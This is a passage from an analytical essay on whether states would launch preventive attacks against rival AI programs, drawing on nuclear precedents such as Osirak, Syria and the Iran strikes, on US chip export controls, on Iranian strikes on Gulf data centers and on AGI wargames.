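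Applying the theory to AI also means extending it. The 2023 study left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states may see little benefit in limiting those. But their later chapter treats AI as this kind of technology. Their prediction about AI may well be right, but it rests more on their reasoning about inspections than on the historical cases.

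### How nuclear bargains divided the technology

Nuclear technology raised a milder form of the same problem. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries with nuclear technology would share it for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency he proposed to oversee this sharing, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), began work in 1957. An American official warned in 1955 that many countries would be able to make large amounts of material "equally useful for peaceful or military purposes." India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

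The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to separate peaceful uses of nuclear technology from military ones. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognized their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they kept that promise. The treaty did not ban enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, but it required these countries to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear activities.

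The line between civilian and military nuclear programs was dangerously unclear. The State Department concluded in 1968 that the countries with the most advanced civilian programs would be the closest to a bomb. Iran has long claimed that Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich uranium, and the United States has disputed that reading.

But civilian and military nuclear work can at least be separated. Power plants usually run on uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, while bombs normally use about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference without learning much else. According to Vaynman and Volpe, West German officials feared in 1967 that inspectors from the Soviet bloc would steal industrial secrets, but only secrets about nuclear technology. The officials also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not secretly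 building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack. A nuclear bargain can therefore remove the motive for preventive action while letting the target keep its power plants.

### Why the same bargain fails for AI

With AI, a rival cannot easily ask a country to give up the weapon and keep the rest. Suppose a weapon is worth 0.3 to the country that would acquire it and would cost its rival 0.4, and that the civilian technology is worth 0.5. If inspectors can separate the two, the country gives up only the weapon. Allowing for 0.05 in inspection costs, it would accept any payment above 0.35, and the rival would pay up to 0.4, so both could gain from a deal. If the two are inseparable, the country has to give up everything, and it would want at least 0.8. No payment the rival would make is enough. (These numbers too are invented.)

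The more useful civilian AI becomes, the more a country would demand for giving it up. A state that once considered stopping a rival's development with trade concessions or security guarantees might no longer be able to offer enough, and would then have to choose between accepting the shift in power and attacking. Civilian value can therefore make force more likely, even though it also gives states more to lose by attacking.

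Civilian value could also give the rising state something to offer its rival in exchange for peace. If AI produced an extra 0.3 in the first period and the rising state gave all of it to its rival, the baseline limit would rise from 0.067 to 0.1. Mueller suggests that American and Chinese companies might develop AI together or exchange technology, and that rewards work best if they continue only while the other side behaves well. Unlike a promise about the distant future, a continuing reward gives the rival something to lose by attacking. But shared technology could also make the rival better at sabotage, as Mueller acknowledges, and the companies that own the technology would have to agree to share it.

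Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behavior instead of technology. A ban on certain cyberattacks, for instance, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But a state can respond to a violation only after the damage has occurred. That may be tolerable for ordinary military uses, but a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage cannot wait for proof of misuse, because by then it might be unable to respond.

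### A cartel of states and firms

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a way to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. They note that states put missiles in silos for their own reasons, which made arms control easier. The leading AI countries and companies could deliberately do something similar by forming a cartel that required every military AI system to carry a mark that inspectors could verify. Military systems might also run on special hardware or isolated networks and produce explanations of their decisions. The cartel would audit its members and require other countries to follow the same rules to receive advanced military AI or security guarantees.

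This could help the leading powers even if they continued to compete. They could display their strength without hiding it among civilian products, and could still limit particularly dangerous systems later. Vaynman and Volpe's model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries set conditions on sales of nuclear technology.

They also think companies would join for commercial reasons. Buyers pay more for wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, for example. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also make compliance cheaper, as their customs agencies do under the Kimberley Process, which is meant to keep diamonds from financing wars. AI companies might join for similar reasons, especially if governments bought only from members.

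The commercial incentive may be weaker than these examples suggest. The leading AI developers earn very little from defense contracts compared with what they earn from businesses and consumers, and Anthropic has already publicly refused a Pentagon demand. A government could bar companies outside the cartel from its whole market, but that would force them to join rather than offer them a premium for joining.

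A more serious problem is that a mark identifies only the systems a state chooses to mark. Inspectors could confirm that a marked system was military, but an unmarked one might be civilian or a military system in disguise. To tell which, inspectors would need the intrusive access that puts AI in the dead zone. The Soviets, by contrast, had a military reason to build silos and could not hide them from satellites. An army loses nothing by leaving a digital mark off its software, and it may gain an advantage.

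The cartel would also need a way to keep outsiders from getting the same technology. Horowitz and Kahn see no input that would allow this, and Vaynman and Volpe similarly reject control by a single dominant country because they think AI is too widely spread. With several members, their cartel would control more of the supply than one country could, but it could still do little about open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

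Vaynman and Volpe expect the cartel to work only if no member can keep an advantage secret for long and the gains from cheating are small. In particular, the first country to develop AGI must not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its enemies. The rules also must not expose corporate information that would weaken a member's wider position. These conditions are reasonable, but they exclude the situation in which a preventive attack is most likely. A government that believed superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage would expect its rivals to cheat, and might cheat first.

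The cartel might even make some attacks easier. If a country moved its military AI onto separate hardware and networks, a rival could sabotage those systems with less harm to civilian users and less risk of losing trade. The separation might also reassure the rival that the civilian AI was harmless. A government that relied on civilian users to protect its military AI would have good reason to keep it on the same hardware and networks as civilian AI.

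## What states have done to nuclear programs and about AI

Civilian uses have not reliably protected nuclear programs from attack. Several states have bombed reactors and enrichment plants that their owners described as peaceful, including some that were under international inspection at the time. Governments have so far taken much milder steps against each other's AI, at least in public.

### Which nuclear programs drew attacks

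In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 in which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Some of these attacks came during wars with other causes. Iraq, for instance, repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr during their war in the 1980s.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) examines what leads to such attacks, using cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities to delay its getting the bomb, or seriously considered doing so. The data therefore include cases such as China in the 1960s, where leaders discussed an attack but dropped the plan. They probably omit some plans that closed governments discussed in secret, because evidence of these discussions depends on what governments reveal.

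Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously plan to, if the two states had fought before, if the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests diverged. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for past violent conflict. This rules out a calculation error, but not a problem with the choice of cases.

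All three conditions make a state more afraid of what its rival would do with greater power, and Burdette and Demelash also treat that fear as a cause of preventive attack. If the same pattern held for AI, the United States would be the more likely attacker, because it faces an autocratic rival and China does not.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers, who accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. This suggests that the prospect of lost trade or bad publicity may not protect AI developers. But the targets in the study had no nuclear weapons, so an attacker could expect to survive any retaliation. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether China would attack the United States, or the reverse.

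### Why Washington left China's program alone

In 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint or separate action against China's nuclear program. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the following month.

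A State Department study that year had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much, because the United States would remain far stronger. It also concluded that bombing would only delay the program and would be very damaging politically. In the small model, this means Δ was modest and a strike would not have worked for long. The judgment has held up well, since China did not use its bomb to drive the United States out of Asia, and within eight years the United States was seeking China as a partner against the Soviet Union.

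In August 1964, satellite photographs helped American analysts identify China's nuclear test site, but they thought China had too little plutonium to test before the end of the year. China's first bomb used enriched uranium instead. A strike planned around the plutonium estimate could have hit the wrong plants. A government trying to stop a rival's AI might make a similar mistake if it counted chips and missed a better algorithm.

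### What Israel gained in Iraq and Syria

Israel lost no aircraft when it destroyed the Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq was already at war with Iran and in no position to retaliate. The Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and the United States delayed delivery of some fighter aircraft for a few months, but these consequences were minor for a government that believed the reactor threatened its survival.

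The benefit of the raid is harder to judge. It blocked one route to a bomb, but French technicians and international inspectors had access to Osirak, and some analysts doubt that the reactor could have produced much plutonium unnoticed. The raid also pushed Iraq toward enriching uranium in secret, which was harder to monitor. Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into enrichment after the attack, and outsiders learned the scale of that work only after the 1991 war had ended it.

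In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Israel had shown its evidence to President George W. Bush, but he preferred diplomacy. American agencies had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had low confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons program. The two allies reached opposite decisions from much the same intelligence, which fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings well because Israel had fought several wars with Syria.

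Israel did not publicly admit attacking Syria's reactor until 2018. Its silence let Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, pretend that he had lost nothing important, so he had less need to retaliate. As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Syria's program had depended on foreign help and a single building, whereas Iraq had its own scientists and could start again by another method.

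Leading AI developers are more like Iraq in this respect, because thousands of their employees know how to repeat the work. An attack might also be harder to keep secret, since customers notice when a popular model goes offline. However, a corrupted training run could pass for an ordinary engineering failure.

### Iran since 2025

Around 2010, before Iran's enrichment plants were bombed, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz plant. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced the centrifuges fairly quickly, so the attack delayed its program only slightly, and no war followed. Stuxnet is probably the closest nuclear precedent for the cyberattacks that supporters of MAIM have in mind.

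Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined it. Estimates of how long the strikes set back Iran's nuclear program varied widely. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated a few months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years," and by July 2 the Pentagon had settled on one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things, since rebuilding an enrichment industry takes much longer than making one bomb from material already in hand.

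Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to: three to six months before the attacks, and about nine months to a year after them. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating and added about six months to the time Iran would need.

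Delaney's case for MAIM also requires a six-month delay, but a delay of that length would be less useful against an AI developer than it has been against Iran. Iran's delay has lasted longer than six months because Iran has not started rebuilding. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025, according to Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*. An AI developer with customers and competitors would start rebuilding at once, so its delay would last only six months.

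The attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. IAEA inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran has since kept them out of the bombed sites, and they cannot verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

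Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, the day the bombing began. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

In Debs and Monteiro's game-theoretic model, good detection prevents war. The model treats the ability to detect a weapons program as constant, but the attack on Iran reduced that ability.

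Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it, and it accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for strikes. Iran has its own reasons for making this argument, and its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty predate the bombing. But the argument also reflects the assurance problem that Debs described in the case of Iraq.

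Eight months after the first campaign, on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel started a new war against Iran. President Trump said that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. His intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, contradicted him in written testimony in March, stating that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium (Hall and Schneid, 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). When a senator asked whether the nuclear threat had been imminent, she said that only the president could determine that.

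It is hard to say how far fear of a bomb caused this war. The missing uranium was a danger regardless of the condition of the plants. But the American attacks concentrated on conventional forces, military industry and Iran's leaders, and after two months the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb had not changed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other reasons, including that Iran was building up missiles and drones as a "shield" around its nuclear program, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. That is also a preventive motive, because a state that expects attacking to become more dangerous has a reason to attack sooner.

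The second war has done far more economic and political harm than the first. Iran severely restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the price of crude rose from about $67 a barrel to more than $100 at times. CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* calls the war a key factor in the Republicans' midterm defeat. It also reports that Israel is worried about how fast Iran is moving its nuclear and military facilities underground, and that the U.S. and Israel were considering a third round of attacks in November.

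A government that plans to use force to hold back a rival's AI should probably expect the same sequence. Each attack gives the target a reason to hide and harden what is left, so the next attack requires more resources and relies on poorer intelligence.

### Chip controls as prevention without force

The main preventive action against an AI program so far has been an export control. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it planned to refuse most applications. The department said it was concerned about military uses, including weapons design and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies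 but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

Sullivan was talking about a future gain in Chinese power, which makes the policy preventive. It differs from the attacks on nuclear programs because the state that acted was ahead and could use chokepoints it and its allies controlled. Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to fight to keep an AI monopoly than to break one, which suggests that the leader may also be the one to use milder methods.

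The controls also work differently from MAIM, which deters a rival by threatening harm unless it stops a specified activity. Washington set no such condition for China and only tried to make Chinese progress harder.

US policy on AI chip exports has changed direction several times. In October 2023 the Biden administration closed a gap that had let Nvidia design chips just below the limits and sell them to China, and in December 2024 it also restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Trump administration scrapped a planned system of worldwide limits in May 2025. That year it also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again.

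The seven-month average gap that Epoch AI measured doesn't show whether the controls slowed China down, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is weaker evidence that the controls failed than it seemed at the time, because the company trained the model behind R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the rules tightened in late 2023.

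DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips troubled his company more than any lack of money. He had little reason to exaggerate, since the remark gave Washington an argument for keeping the ban. The delays at Zhipu and signs of a widening gap in late 2026 also suggest that the controls have had some effect. I would guess they have delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years, but the slower effort to build up Chinese chipmakers may eventually cancel out that delay.

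China has responded by restricting rare earths and telling its companies to avoid some American chips. Four years of open preventive action between two nuclear powers have led to trade retaliation but not war. This is moderately reassuring about such measures, though a state may accept slower progress more calmly than the destruction of its data centers.

### Why Iran hit data centers in the Gulf

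Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers on March 1, 2026, a day after the American and Israeli attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports Amazon's account that drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

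The attack looks at first like the kind of strike MAIM predicts. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centers in any conflict. The American military used Amazon's cloud for some of its work, including running Anthropic's model Claude, which it reportedly used to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran.

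But Iran's explanations concerned the war it was already fighting. Its Fars News Agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site to learn about such centers' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran hit a site in Bahrain again on April 1, and its Revolutionary Guards gave a similar explanation for the strikes, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). None of this suggests that Iran was trying to stop American companies from developing better models, most of which they train in the United States.

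One way to judge whether an attack is preventive is to ask what the victim could have done to avoid it. A preventive attacker would want AI work to stop. In April Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a campus planned in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. The threat was conditional on Washington carrying out its own threats against Iranian power plants, and Iran was prepared to leave the campus alone otherwise (Tarre, 2026, *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus*).

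The Guards later claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles in response to an American attack on a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. Whether or not the missiles did that much damage, the Guards again gave retaliation as their motive.

Iran has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally, so it is one of the states that cannot take reassurance from Fearon's argument about AGI. It could have had an unannounced preventive motive, but the simpler explanation is that it hit visible American property within range, in countries it was attacking anyway.

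The strikes still offer some evidence of how preventive attacks might go. Data centers are large and hard to hide, and an attacker can shut one down by destroying its outdoor cooling equipment. Yet the March attack caused only limited, local disruption. Banks, payment services and delivery apps went down, and Amazon told its customers to move their work elsewhere. Amazon designs its services so that losing one site causes little disruption, but losing several close together can leave too few machines to handle the work.

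A large training run would probably be harder to move than a bank's website because it needs many thousands of closely connected chips. An attack could therefore delay a training run for longer, but the Gulf strikes did not test this.

### What an absence of attacks can show

In 2025 MIRI asked why states were not already sabotaging each other's AI programs. Strikes in the Gulf made for other reasons do not answer that question. Sabotage may be happening in secret, since neither the attacker nor an embarrassed victim may want to reveal it. Alternatively, governments may never be willing to take such a risk, or few leaders may yet believe that a decisive shift in power is near.

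The last possibility makes the quiet years weak evidence that governments are unwilling to attack. Suppose that a government's leaders have a 10 percent chance each year of expecting a decisive shift, and that when they expect one, they attack with a 30 percent chance that year. The chance of an attack is then 3 percent a year, and the chance of four years without one is 89 percent. An observer who at first thought it equally likely that governments would behave this way or would never attack should still put the chance of the former at 47 percent after four quiet years.

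If the leaders had expected a decisive shift throughout, four peaceful years would have lowered that chance to 19 percent. These numbers are invented. Peace is informative only once leaders are convinced they have something to prevent, and it is hard to show that leaders in Washington or Beijing are convinced of this about AI.

Nuclear history is more informative on this point because every government after 1945 knew what the bomb could do. Even so, most nuclear programs were never attacked, including China's, which American leaders took very seriously.

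### What exercises add

RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, which put people in a situation that has not yet arisen. Participants play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator playing the national security adviser presents a crisis, and the participants have to recommend a response.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants first learn from American intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

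Much of the discussion was about whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Many of their proposals were domestic, such as investing more money, relaxing energy rules and giving developers access to sensitive government data.

Participants who expected being first to bring a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Others, who worried more about safety, were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

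This supports the view that belief in a decisive advantage drives the case for prevention. It also raises a concern, missing from the formal models, that the leaders most inclined to act would have the least patience for reviews that might catch an intelligence error.

Intelligence Rising, an older game, typically has four teams, which play leading AI companies and states such as China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers concluded that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI." Companies also tended to stress safety when they spoke to governments and neglect it among themselves. These findings come from facilitators' impressions of 43 games, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would.

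In the MIRI exercises, both sides secretly sabotaged each other, which suggests that rivals may choose covert methods over military force. Results may differ between games as much because of the rules as because of the players. When a game offers military action as a move and ends after an afternoon, a losing team has little reason to hold back, since its players will not face an election, a trade embargo or a nuclear response.

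A scenario also gives participants some information that a real government would have to find out. In Two Moonshots, the intelligence agencies have already learned of China's decision and its deadline. Real officials might get a much vaguer warning, or hear nothing until a company announced a result. Americans playing China may also attribute American fears to its leaders, which matters if Chinese leaders care less about AGI than Americans suppose.

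The small number of runs also limits the conclusions. If all six runs of a scenario ended without an attack, and the runs were independent, the true chance of an attack in each run could still be as high as 39 percent. At that rate, six peaceful runs would occur about 5 percent of the time. Stokes proposes an exercise on when Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI, in which officials would at least answer direct questions about force. Their answers would be better evidence of their own assumptions than of what a president would do.
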